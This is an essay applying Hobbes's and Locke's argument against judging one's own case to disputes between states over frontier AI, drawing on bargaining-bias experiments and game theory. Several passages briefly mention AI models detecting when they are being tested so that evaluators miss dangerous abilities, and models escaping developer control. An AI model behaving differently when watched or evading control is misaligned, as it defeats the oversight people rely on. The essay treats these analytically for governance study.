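# Judging One's Own Case: Locke, Hobbes and the International Governance of AI

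## What the argument says and why it is asked of AI

Two governments may disagree about whether a new artificial intelligence (AI) model is safe. Suppose a company in one state builds the model, and its government tests it and declares it safe to release. A second government, relying on what it can learn from a distance, concludes that the model endangers everyone, including its own citizens. No court or agency has the authority to decide which government is right, so each acts on its own judgment. The second may come to think that a danger this large entitles it to act alone to stop the model.

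The seventeenth-century English philosophers Thomas Hobbes and John Locke wrote about people in much the same position. They argued that people without a common judge cannot live securely, because each decides his own disputes, and that they therefore have good reason to appoint one. Neither was thinking mainly of states, or of AI at all. But if their argument applies to states developing AI, it bears on who should make the final decision on whether a model is too dangerous to build or release.

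### The state of nature and the way out of it

Both philosophers start from the state of nature, the condition of parties who have no common authority to settle their disputes. It is a relation between parties, so it can exist at any time, not only in a primitive past. In the *Second Treatise*, Locke gives the example of a Swiss and an Indian who strike a bargain in the woods of America. Both ought to keep their word, but they remain in a state of nature with one another because they share no authority that could hear a complaint. Locke writes that where people have no such authority to appeal to, each is "Judge for himself, and Executioner".

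Hobbes thought this condition unbearable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* reconstructs his reasoning, people are similar enough in strength that nobody is safe from the rest, and each may do whatever he sincerely judges necessary to stay alive. Almost anything might turn out to be necessary, so in practice this is a right to everything. Goods are scarce, and a minority of people enjoy having power over others. A peaceful person who fears an attack therefore has reason to strike first. Hobbes could conclude that the state of nature is a state of war without assuming that most people are wicked.

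In Locke's milder version, reason teaches everyone a law of nature that forbids harming others in their life, health, liberty or possessions. A law has no effect unless somebody enforces it, and by nature nobody has authority over anybody else, so everyone has an equal right to punish offenders. That right causes trouble because people can know the law and still refuse to see that it applies to them. Locke says they lack a settled law that all of them acknowledge, an impartial judge with authority, and enough power behind the judge to carry out the sentence.

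The solution is the social contract, an agreement in which people give up their private judgment of disputes and accept that of a public authority. For Hobbes, this authority is the sovereign, a person or assembly with final authority to judge and enforce. He wanted the sovereign's power undivided and unlimited. Any limit invites a dispute about whether the sovereign has overstepped it, which somebody must then judge, and so on without end. For Locke, people give their power to judge and punish to the community, which decides by standing rules that are the same for everyone. Later philosophers have mostly treated the contract as a test of what free and equal people would agree to, though Locke put considerable weight on actual consent.

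The two men were also writing against different opponents. Hobbes, who had lived through the English Civil War, published *Leviathan* in 1651 to refute people who thought that subjects might dispute, divide or throw off the power over them. In its fifteenth chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he argues against those who count rebellion as a religious merit, and against a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Locke was writing against Sir Robert Filmer, a defender of royal power. According to E-International Relations, Filmer dismissed the idea that people are born free and equal as a fiction contrary to the word of God, and derived political obligation from family and custom. Locke attacked Filmer's views in the first of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) and set out his alternative in the second.

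That alternative also ruled out Hobbes's sovereign. Locke pointed out that an absolute monarch is still a man judging his own case, only with a multitude at his command, and he thought people were better off in the state of nature than under such a ruler. Hobbes thought almost any government was better than civil war, so although both believed people need a judge, they disagreed about how bad a judge people should accept.

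### The argument in steps

With those differences set aside, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some parties have no common judge, meaning a third party whose ruling both sides are bound to accept.
2. When they fall out, each party therefore decides for itself who is right, and enforces its own decision as far as it can.
3. Verdicts of this kind do not settle disputes. The disputes stay open, or the parties settle them by force.
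4. This leaves every party worse off than it would be under a judge who bound them all.
5. So each party has reason to accept a common judge, provided that the others do too.

Step 2 follows almost directly from step 1. Step 3 needs more support, and Hobbes gives two grounds for it in a single sentence. The first, the partiality argument, is that a stake in the outcome distorts the verdict. The second, the equal-standing argument, is that if one party may judge, so may its opponent, which leaves the dispute unsettled even when both are fair.

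Hobbes divides a controversy into a question of fact, whether somebody did the thing, and a question of right, whether the law forbids it. Unless the parties agree to abide by someone else's judgment, he writes, they are "as far from peace as ever". The two governments with their AI model face both kinds of question. They may disagree about what the model can do, for instance whether it would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Even if they agree on that, they may disagree about how much risk one state may impose on the rest.

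Step 4 is a comparison whose result depends on how much damage the unresolved disputes do and on what the judge would be like, which Hobbes and Locke disagree about. A party that expects to win its disputes by force may also doubt that it has anything to gain from having a judge. Hobbes tried to rule this out by assuming that nobody is strong enough to be secure alone.

The proviso in step 5 raises a difficulty that Hobbes recognized. He held that mutual promises are invalid while either side has reason to fear that the other will break its promise, and that only a power able to punish both can remove that fear. People in a state of nature have no such power over them, so they have to create one by agreement at a time when agreements are least reliable.

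Lawyers had the underlying idea long before Hobbes and Locke. A fourth-century Roman law, translated in Scott's *The Enactments of Justinian* (1932), forbids anyone to act as judge in his own case. In *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610), the English judge Edward Coke applied the maxim to London's College of Physicians, whose censors had fined and jailed an unlicensed doctor and stood to receive half of the fine. Coke was working within an existing court, whereas Hobbes and Locke were explaining why people should want courts at all.

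### Why AI raises the question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing images or analysing data, and people adapt it to uses its makers may not have planned. The United States and China lead the field, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* treats their lead as a serious problem for everyone else.

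The risks cross borders partly because the models do. A model trained in California can have users in Lagos, Buenos Aires, Berlin and Jakarta at the same time, as *Algorithmic Sovereignty* points out, but the regulation that might restrain it is national or at most regional. The harms can also cross borders when the model does not. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) among the growing concerns. An infection that starts in one country can spread to others that never had access to the model, and an attacker can break into computers on another continent.

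Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They cite experts who think it could cause human extinction if it pursued aims its makers did not intend. If this fear is well founded, people in every state bear a risk that a few governments and companies choose to run. Even if it is exaggerated, governments that share it will disagree with those that do not. Steps 1 to 3 require only that disagreement, but step 4 is harder to support without some real danger, either from the AI itself or from what frightened states might do about it.

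Evidence alone may not end such a disagreement. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so evaluators can miss a dangerous ability. Developers also have a stake in the results, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends outside review partly to counter their confirmation bias and conflicted incentives. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives governments a common summary of the science. More than 100 experts worked on it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Governments that disagree can both consult the report, but it has no authority to rule on a particular model.

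The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for discussing how to govern it, but Chatham House judges that the UN generally cannot override sovereign states on technology, and that most international institutions lack the means to enforce anything against them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement.

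Without a judge, a state that feels threatened may enforce its own verdict. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* describes states that fear a rival's dominance and calculate that crippling its AI projects is their safest remaining option. These states resemble Hobbes's neighbour who strikes first.

### How far anyone has made this argument about AI

Nobody seems to have published a scholarly version of the argument in which states judge their own AI and one another's, though an obscure one may exist. In the nearest academic work, *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) mainly examine the relation between a government and its own people. They compare the use and governance of AI in public life, including automated welfare and policing decisions, with the standards of five social contract theorists, including Hobbes and Locke. They ask whether citizens could see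 such authority as legitimate and consent to it, and find that current practice falls short on all five accounts. They also note that AI reaches across the world while most governing bodies have authority only over a territory.

Computer scientists have applied Hobbes's ideas to software. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) uses his account to study cooperation among learning programs. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), simulated agents rob and resist one another while resources are scarce, and the state of nature is considered over once every agent answers to a single sovereign, either directly or through a chain of other agents. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) moves further from politics, treating the social contract as an early theory of how minds with different pictures of the world can predict one another.

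The essay *Lev-AI-athan* raises the possibility that a future AI could itself be the sovereign. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* uses the state of nature to examine how AI will affect the social order, and the Cato Institute's *Locke, Meet Claude* draws on Locke to defend access to AI tools within the United States. None of these essays is about states that disagree over a model.

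The parts of such an argument exist in separate works. *From Each Individual as Judge, Jury and Executioner to Each Nation*, a blog post, extends Locke's point from persons to nations but does not discuss AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deals with AI without discussing Locke or Hobbes. In one of its schemes, an international body approves or rejects each developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

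The closest anyone comes to joining the parts of the argument is You on AI, a website of imagined dialogues. In its *Thomas Hobbes vs James C Scott on AI*, an invented Hobbes calls the race between laboratories and nations a state of nature. In its *Thomas Hobbes vs Andy Clark on AI*, he asks who settles an urgent dispute when no power stands above the parties. That is the right question, but a fictional speech carries little authority, so the application to AI is largely a reconstruction. The steps come from Hobbes and Locke, and the claim that AI fits them needs its own defence.

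### Two conclusions

If the argument does fit, it might support either of two conclusions. One is that states should accept an international AI authority, a body with power to set rules for frontier AI, find facts about compliance, or rule on breaches. On this view, states are in a state of nature, like the people Hobbes and Locke described, and should leave it in the same way.

The other conclusion is that a two-tier regime, which lets some states build or judge frontier AI and denies this to others, is unfair. If a stake in the outcome makes a party unfit to judge, then the leading AI states are unfit to approve their own models, and they have no more right than anyone else to judge other people's.

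Either conclusion could hold without the other. If every state were free to build what it liked and to judge the result for itself, no state would hold a privilege and the complaint about unequal rights would no longer apply, but all of them would be in the condition that step 2 describes. Or suppose that the United States and China set up a tribunal for disputes between themselves and barred everyone else from building frontier models. That might settle the most dangerous disputes, but the barred states would still have nobody to appeal to.

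## Why a party with a stake judges badly

Both conclusions rest partly on the partiality argument, which few people would deny outright. A stake in the outcome can spoil a judgment by changing what the judge believes or by setting his interests against other people's. The evidence that it changes beliefs is well known but mixed.

### Heat, neglect and the unavoidable bribe

Locke raises this point as an objection to his own theory that everyone in the state of nature may punish offenders. He expects critics to reply that self-love will make people favour themselves and their friends, and that passion and revenge will carry them too far in punishing everybody else. He concedes this in section 13 of the *Second Treatise*. When someone has done wrong, one of the two people judging the case is the wrongdoer, and Locke adds that a man unjust enough to injure his brother "will scarce be so just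 as to condemn himself for it".

Locke adds in section 125 that people are too careless about other people's cases, as well as too heated about their own. A government with both faults would treat a rival's risky model as an outrage and take little interest in the harm its own companies' models did to foreigners. A country that suffered such harm and was too weak to punish it could not count on anyone else to do so.

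A party with a stake can judge badly even in good faith. In *Inconveniences of the State of Nature and Their Remedy*, Mack points out that people may believe they are enforcing the law when they are using unjust force, and that others who expect this may rush to bad judgments of their own. Locke thought such trouble was rare in simple societies, where everyone could see whether a man had taken more than his share. Money made holdings larger and more complicated, which led to honest disputes. Mack imagines a farmer who draws so much water for irrigation that a mill downstream stops working. Self-interest can sway a judgment more easily when the right answer is less obvious, and it is seldom obvious whether a new AI model is dangerous.

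In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes presumes that everyone acts for his own benefit, and concludes that nobody is a fit arbitrator in his own cause. Because this is a presumption, the other side does not have to prove that a particular judge is corrupt. Hobbes extends the rule to outsiders: anyone who would get more profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory than from the other's has taken "an unavoidable bribe", and no one can be obliged to trust him. The bribe comes with the judge's position, whether or not he asked for it. A close ally of the United States or China would probably fail Hobbes's test on honour alone, which leaves fewer states fit to judge a quarrel between the two.

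A partial judge also discourages people from taking their disputes to any judge, which is why Hobbes calls him a cause of war.

Locke and Hobbes object for slightly different reasons. Locke describes how a stake affects a person's judgment, while Hobbes is concerned with whom the losing side has reason to trust. A government could meet Locke's objection by judging its own model fairly, but the rest of the world would have no way of knowing that it had, and Hobbes would still say that nobody had to accept the result.

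### False beliefs and divergent interests

A stake might lead a government to believe something false, such as that a dangerous model is safe. It might also get every fact right and still make a choice that is bad for the world, because most of the harm would fall on other countries. A simple formula shows how this second failure works.

Suppose that a state will gain B from releasing a model. There is a probability p that the model causes a disaster, which would cost the world L in total, and the state itself would bear a share s of that loss. The world's expected loss is then pL, and the state's is spL. A state that considers only itself proceeds when

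B > spL

but the world as a whole should stop when

B < pL.

When B lies between spL and pL, both conditions hold, so the state has good reason to release a model that the world has good reason to stop.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit B is 10, the loss L from a disaster is 1000, the chance p of disaster is 2%, and the state counts a share s of 20% of the loss. The world's expected loss is 2% of 1000, or 20, which is twice the benefit. The state counts only 4 of that, which is less than the benefit, so it goes ahead. The world should accept a chance of disaster of up to B/L, or 1%, while the state will accept up to B/(sL), or 5%. Better evidence about p would not remove this difference, since nobody is wrong about p.

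A biased estimate can lead even a government that counts foreign losses in full to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a government badly wants the model released and persuades itself that the risk is 0.5% when it is really 2%. If it counts only its own losses, its expected loss falls from 4 to 1, but it would have released the model anyway. If it counts foreign losses in full, the true risk gives an expected loss of 20 against a gain of 10, and it would have stopped. With the biased estimate, the expected loss is only 5, so it proceeds.

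The formula also allows a rough comparison of the two failures. A state that bears only a fifth of the loss accepts five times as much risk as the world should. Bias alone would have the same effect only if it shrank the state's estimate of the risk to a fifth of its true value. If bias lowered the estimate by only a tenth, a state that would otherwise have accepted a 5% risk would accept one of about 5.6%. Being wrong by a factor of five would be a gross error for a risk that engineers can measure, such as the failure rate of a bridge, but that error is much easier to make about a kind of disaster that has never happened, on which even people with no stake disagree.

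The formula assumes that the state keeps the whole benefit, but an AI model might also speed up medical research abroad. A state that received the same share of the benefits as of the losses would decide exactly as the world should, since s would appear on both sides and cancel out. The state would take too much risk if its share of the benefits were larger than its share of the losses, and would be too cautious if it were smaller.

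The partiality argument counts against a government that calls a foreign model dangerous as well as one that calls its own model safe. Suppose a rival state would get none of the benefit of a release and bear 30% of the loss. It would want the model stopped at any risk above zero. If the true risk were 0.5%, the world's expected loss would be 5 and the release would be worthwhile, but the rival would still object because it would expect to lose 1.5 and gain nothing. It would have even more reason to object if the release put it behind in a race.

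### One case file, two readings

Arithmetic is enough to show that parties' interests diverge, but the claim that a stake distorts belief needs evidence. The best-known comes from experiments in which the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues asked students to negotiate over a road accident.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes a 1993 experiment in which eighty undergraduates and eighty law students read the file of a Texas case. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. The researchers deliberately chose an ambiguous case. No witness saw the collision, the driver had been drinking earlier in the day, and the motorcyclist may have been careless too. Each student played one side, chosen at random, and guessed what a judge had awarded. Although everyone had read the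 same pages, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants', and the settlements they considered fair were $17,709 higher. Both gaps are large compared with the actual award of $30,560. The further apart two opponents were, the longer they took to settle and the more often they failed to.

That result might also arise because stubborn people both guess in their own favour and refuse to settle, without the guesses causing the refusal. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues tested this by varying when students learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file, while others read the file and made their guesses first (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Since roles and timing were assigned at random, stubbornness cannot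 explain the difference. The likelier explanation is that people who already have a side read the evidence in its favour. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, likewise found that negotiators remembered more of the information that supported their own position.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Early knowledge of one's role again reduced settlements, but by much less. Their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the new data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still count the replication as a success, partly because participants' tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour fully accounted for the drop in settlements. The bias is probably real, but the early estimates of its size look too high.

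A study outside the laboratory found a similar effect. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions at four international competitions, where organisers assign speakers to a side at random and give them fifteen minutes to prepare. Before anyone had spoken, debaters were already more inclined to believe factual statements that helped their side, and more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. On both measures, the two sides differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which means that roughly 60% of the speakers on one side would lean further towards it than the average speaker on the other, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Being given a side made little difference to how debaters divided money between charities.

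Schwardmann and colleagues put these effects at about a fifth of the laboratory average, but they were hard to remove. They changed little after participants spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments, and a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy did not clearly reduce them. The participants had acquired their stake only fifteen minutes earlier and would argue for something else in the next round. A government that has spent years and a lot of money on an AI programme has more to protect.

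Listing the weaknesses of one's own case may partly correct this bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 MBA students negotiate the motorcycle case and asked about half of them to make such a list first. Opponents' predictions of the award differed by an average of $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it. The share of pairs that failed to settle was 35% (nine of 26) without the list and 4% (one of 23) with it. The sample is small, but the difference is striking for an exercise that takes so little effort.

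Simply telling people about the bias had not helped in the researchers' earlier work. Disputants who heard about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Governments may therefore not correct themselves even once they understand the problem, because each can accept the partiality argument in full and apply it only to the other.

Loewenstein has suggested making use of the bias. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, he thinks that people with a strong bias can hardly imagine a third party disagreeing with them. If so, two governments that are both sure they are right may agree to a judge more readily than two that have doubts. At least one of them will be surprised by the ruling and may regret agreeing.

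### When the accused is one's own country

The students given the motorcycle case were assigned a side, whereas most people are born into their country. Researchers have tested in several studies whether people judge the same act differently depending on which country committed it.

*Social identity and perceptions of torture* (Tarrant, Branscombe and colleagues, 2012) describes two studies in which British and American participants read a news report about the torture of a terrorist suspect. Some believed that their own country's security services were responsible, and others that another country's were. Participants thought the torture more morally justified when their own side had done it. Nyla Branscombe, one of the researchers, told NPR (2014) that people change their standard for judging how severe a harm is when their own group's identity is at stake. In Hobbes's terms, the two sides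 can agree on the question of fact and still disagree on the question of right. A government could likewise accept a worrying AI test result and then decide that the acceptable level of risk was higher than it had thought.

There is also evidence of the other fault Locke described, carelessness about other people's cases. In *We're All the Same*, participants condemned a Russian attack on Ukraine a little less severely than a Russian attack on their own country. This difference came from people high in national narcissism, roughly the belief that one's nation is exceptional and that others fail to appreciate it. People low in national narcissism judged the two attacks alike.

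People may support less punishment for abuses by their compatriots because they see the events from the perpetrators' point of view. *Stepping into Perpetrators' Shoes* tests this explanation in experiments, two of them on the conflict between the United States and Iran. When the researchers induced participants to take the perpetrators' perspective, it affected how much punishment they supported.

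But people do not favour their own group in every judgment. Reimer (2025) ran three preregistered experiments (the analysis was fixed in advance) in which 2,776 people judged whether various protest actions were acceptable. They showed no consistent bias towards protesters of their own class, race or gender. People may be more biased by nationality than by class, race or gender, or more defensive about torture and war than about protest. Even so, the experiments are a reason not to assume that every judgment a citizen makes about his own country is slanted.

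*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) cites parallel surveys in China and the United States in which respondents trusted their own government most, and their geopolitical rival least, on the global governance of AI. In the paper's own survey of 405 Chinese users, mostly young, those with more trust in institutions also felt stronger emotional trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, relative to ChatGPT. These answers suggest that a safety verdict from Washington would reassure few people in China, and one from Beijing few Americans, which is the difficulty Hobbes had in mind. They do not prove that anyone is mistaken, since a person may sensibly trust a government that would share his losses over one that would not.

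### From students to governments

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals, many of them students with half an hour to negotiate. Governments decide through agencies, which can employ inspectors, commission rival analyses and dismiss officials who get things wrong. An agency could require a list of weaknesses before approving any model. If bias is a habit of inattention, an organisation might well correct it better than a person.

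Professional training and acting for somebody else have so far not been enough to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky gave a version of the motorcycle case to 468 students at twelve American law schools, who played the lawyers and had no claim of their own. They were still partial to their clients. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of the award but not in their views of what would be fair. Other researchers tried to correct practising lawyers' overconfidence about real cases and could not reproduce the earlier success. They suspected that people with more invested in the outcome resist correction. A study of 2,000 civil trials in California found that clients and their lawyers often rejected offers better than what they later got in court, and that the lawyers' years of experience made no difference.

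*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of wage bargaining in Pennsylvania that may be the nearest parallel to states. Teachers' unions and school boards are organisations that negotiate repeatedly through experienced people, and they too showed a self-serving bias about what was fair. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because, as Autor notes, the negotiators may have been making strategic statements, and some third factor may explain the pattern. There seems to be no comparable study of agencies that approve dangerous technology, so any estimate of how much internal review would help there is largely a guess.

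Even if a review removed all bias, the state's interests would not change. In the invented example, an honest report that the risk is 2% gives a self-interested government good reason to go ahead. The reviewers work for that government and may share in the honour of a national success, so Hobbes would say they too had taken the unavoidable bribe.

A more serious objection to the cost-share argument is that a state suffers from its own catastrophes. If the disaster in the example were ten times worse, so that L = 10,000, with nothing else changed, the state's own expected loss would be 40 against a gain of 10, and it would stop even if it cared nothing for foreigners. The highest risk it would accept would fall from 5% to 0.5%, though that is still five times what the world should accept. In a disaster that killed everyone, a government would lose everything it governs, so the difference between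 its interests and the world's would matter mainly when the risk was very small. The dispute would then be mostly about the size of p, which distorted beliefs can lead a state to misjudge.

Self-interest restrains a state less when the harms are smaller. If criminals used a model mainly to attack hospitals and banks abroad, s might be close to zero, and the state could ignore almost all of the loss. Self-interest is also a weaker restraint in a race. A government that expects its rival to build an equally dangerous model anyway will count only the extra risk its own model adds, which may be far below p.

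The partiality argument also leaves out what the interested party knows. The government of the country where a model was built may be able to inspect it and question its engineers, while an outsider has to rely on published tests. Impartiality improves a verdict only if the judge can also find the facts, so a biased judge who has seen the evidence can come closer to the truth than a neutral one who is guessing.

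In principle, a state could correct its interests without giving up its right to judge. If it had to compensate other countries for all the harm its models did to them, it would bear the whole loss (s would be 1), and its calculation would match the world's. But somebody would have to decide how much it owed, and after the worst disasters there might be nobody left to pay.

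## Why even fair-minded parties cannot each be judge

Hobbes would not let a government decide its own disputes even if it removed every bias from its judgments and counted foreign losses in full. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he argues that even if a man were perfectly fit to judge his own cause ("if he were never so fit"), equity gives both sides the same benefit, so his opponent may judge it as well. If the two judges disagree, the dispute remains unresolved.

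This equal-standing argument applies even when both parties are fair-minded. It assumes only that neither has a better claim than the other to decide, and that honest people sometimes reach different answers. If two governments always agreed about which AI models were safe, both could act as judge without harm.

### Whose reason counts as right

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains honest disagreement by starting with arithmetic. Every sum has a correct answer, but able and careful people still make mistakes, and a total does not become correct because many people have approved it. When two people get different totals, appealing to right reason does not settle the dispute, because each thinks that right reason is on his side. They have to agree to treat some arbitrator's reason as if it were right reason, or their dispute will "come to blows, or be undecided".

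For Hobbes, an arbitrator gives the parties a single answer that both have agreed in advance to accept. He does not claim that the arbitrator is wiser than the parties, and the arbitrator may also be wrong. Hobbes criticizes people who demand that right reason settle a dispute but accept only their own reasoning. He compares them to a card player who, after trumps have been chosen, wants his own longest suit to count as trumps every time.

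Two accountants who disagree about a sum can settle it without an arbitrator by going through it line by line until they find the mistake. Hobbes more or less admits this when he asks who would be stupid enough to make a mistake in geometry and persist in it after somebody else had pointed it out. Parties therefore need an arbitrator most when they cannot easily check each other's work. Two governments could probably settle by inspection how many chips a data centre contains, but they would find it much harder to settle how likely a model is to escape its developers' control.

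Hobbes also thought that people use words of praise and blame differently depending on their temperament and interests, so that "one man calleth wisdom what another calleth fear". A government that held back a model for a year might call this prudence while a rival called it timidity, even if they agreed on every test result.

### Kant's stronger claim

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant went further in *Science of Right* (1797). He argues that until there is public law, each person does "what seems good and right in his own eyes", however well disposed people are. If a right is in dispute, nobody can settle it with authority. Kant says we can know this without any experience of human violence.

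Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, gives the example of two neighbours who disagree in good faith about the boundary between their properties. Neither has a duty to yield, because "[u]nilateral judgment cannot be a law for another person". One of them may give way because the land is not worth a quarrel, or because the other is stronger, but then the result depends on what they happen to want or how strong they are. Good intentions do not solve the problem either, because if a man's only duty were to keep off land he sincerely believed was his neighbour's, his opinion would determine how much land the neighbour owned.

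More detailed rules make disagreement less likely but cannot eliminate it, because somebody still has to decide whether a particular case falls under a rule. A second rule for deciding this would also need somebody to apply it. Suppose a treaty between the United States and China banned any model that gave "substantial help" to a person making a biological weapon. Their officials might disagree about whether saving a trained biologist a week of reading counts as substantial help. If the treaty defined substantial help as a month saved, they might disagree about how to measure the time. In Ripstein's account, the highest court can make mistakes, but its decision is final because the public has authorised it to decide for everyone.

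Hobbes and Kant would differ about two governments that disagreed for decades without threatening each other. Hobbes wanted a judge to keep the peace, so he would have little reason to object to their having none. Kant thought people who choose to remain without public law are in "the highest state of wrong", even if none of them does the others any particular injustice, because nobody's rights are secure. He concluded that a person may force others to join him under a common law, but for states he proposed only a league that members could leave.

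Locke's theory suggests an objection to Kant. If people have rights before there is any government, and anyone may enforce them, then a person who enforces the law correctly is in the right whatever his opponent thinks. This is persuasive in extreme cases. If a model really would kill millions of people, it is hard to believe that a government that recognises the danger has no better claim to stop the model than its developer has to release it. Ripstein allows for such cases to some extent. Somebody who denies that murder is wrong needs restraining, and nobody has to accommodate his opinion. Kant's argument is strongest when both sides accept the same rule and differ over how to apply it. With AI, the two governments may also disagree about whether the case is extreme.

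### How honest governments could disagree about AI

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so any estimate of the danger depends partly on what the person making it already believed. Two people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same evidence without either making a mistake.

Suppose governments A and B both refuse to accept more than a 1% chance that a model is dangerous. They use the same test, which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Before the test, A thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is 1%, and B thinks it is 20%. The model passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the following results.

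A: (0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.2%

B: (0.20 × 0.2) / (0.20 × 0.2 + 0.80 × 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

A should approve the model and B should object to it, although they have the same evidence and the same standard. If the model passed two more tests of the same quality, and the results were independent, B's estimate would fall to about 0.3% and B would approve it too. But the results may not be independent. A dangerous model that passed the first test because it could tell it was being tested would probably pass the others for the same reason, so B should learn little from them.

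A and B might also set different limits on acceptable risk. A country where many people are dying of diseases that AI might help to cure could reasonably accept more risk than a country with fewer such deaths, and no test of the model could show which limit was correct.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

Honest governments will also make mistakes about each other. Suppose two states both keep an agreement on AI, and each judges once a year whether the other is keeping it. Each judgment has a 10% chance of being a false accusation. Over five years they make ten judgments. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one false accusation is about 65%.

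Three states that all judged one another would make thirty judgments in the same period, and the chance of at least one false accusation would be about 96%. If the error rate were only 1%, two states would still have almost a 10% chance of at least one false accusation. Errors may not be independent in practice. If both states relied on the same faulty method of detecting secret training runs, their mistakes would tend to coincide. The chance of at least one false accusation would then be lower than 65%, but the states would be more likely to falsely accuse each other at the same time.

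Even if a common judge erred as often as the parties, its mistakes would have different consequences. Suppose that states A and B both follow the rule of punishing only breaches of their agreement. A wrongly concludes that B has trained a banned model, and cuts off B's supply of chips. B knows that it has done nothing wrong, so it regards the embargo as a breach and retaliates. A believes that the embargo was lawful, so it regards the retaliation as a second offence and punishes that too. Both are following the rule as well as they can, and this could continue until one of them gave up. If a court that both had accepted made the same mistake, B would suffer an injustice, but it would have less reason to treat the ruling as an attack by A.

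### Experiments on private punishment

*Punishment and disagreement in the state of nature* (Barrett, 2019) uses game theory and laboratory experiments to examine Hobbes's and Locke's accounts of life without government. It concludes that people need government mainly to keep the peace among those who disagree about morality, rather than to control the wicked or the relentlessly selfish.

Much of his evidence comes from public goods games. In a typical version, four players each receive 20 coins and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every coin in the pot returns 0.4 coins to each player. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 32 coins, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, he gets 44 and they get 24 each. Each player therefore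 does best by keeping his coins, although the group does best when everyone contributes everything.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing what each had contributed. Contributions rose, which suggests that private punishment of the kind Locke described can work.

Punishment works less well when those punished can retaliate. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), contributors became less willing to punish non-contributors because they might be punished in return. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than in a version without punishment. An earlier version of the paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), found the same decline whether players kept the same partners or met strangers each time. States can nearly always retaliate, so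 this game resembles their situation more closely than Fehr and Gächter's does.

The closest match to the equal-standing argument is *Normative conflicts and feuds* (2012), by Nikiforakis, Charles Noussair and Tom Wilkening, which Barrett cites. They studied groups whose members can reasonably disagree about how they ought to behave. For instance, if some members gain more from the common pot than others, one player may think that everybody should contribute the same amount and another that those who gain more should contribute more. Punishment was much more likely to start a feud when there was such a conflict. The possibility of a feud kept contributions up, but the cost of feuding cancelled out the gain.

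Barrett also cites Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter, who ran public goods games with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, people punished generous contributors as much as they punished free riders. This was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak. Some of this punishment was probably motivated by spite or revenge, so the study is weaker evidence for Barrett's claim about moral disagreement. But it shows that private punishers cannot be relied on to pick the right target.

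The results of these games depend heavily on the details. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested 360 versions with 7,100 participants. In the first round of experiments, allowing punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered groups' earnings by 11% on a scale that adjusts for differences between games. In a second round, the fall in earnings was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Depending on the version, punishment raised earnings by as much as 43% or lowered them by as much as 44%.

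Whether players could talk to one another was more than three times as useful for predicting the effect of punishment as any other factor that Alsobay and colleagues varied, and playing for more rounds improved the effect only when players could talk. This counts against the claim that parties without a judge are bound to do badly, since governments can talk without a judge. There is also reason not to be confident in either direction, because when the researchers asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results of new versions of the game, each group's average forecast was hardly better than assuming the same typical result every time. Nobody should expect to forecast better when the parties are nuclear-armed states and the technology is still changing.

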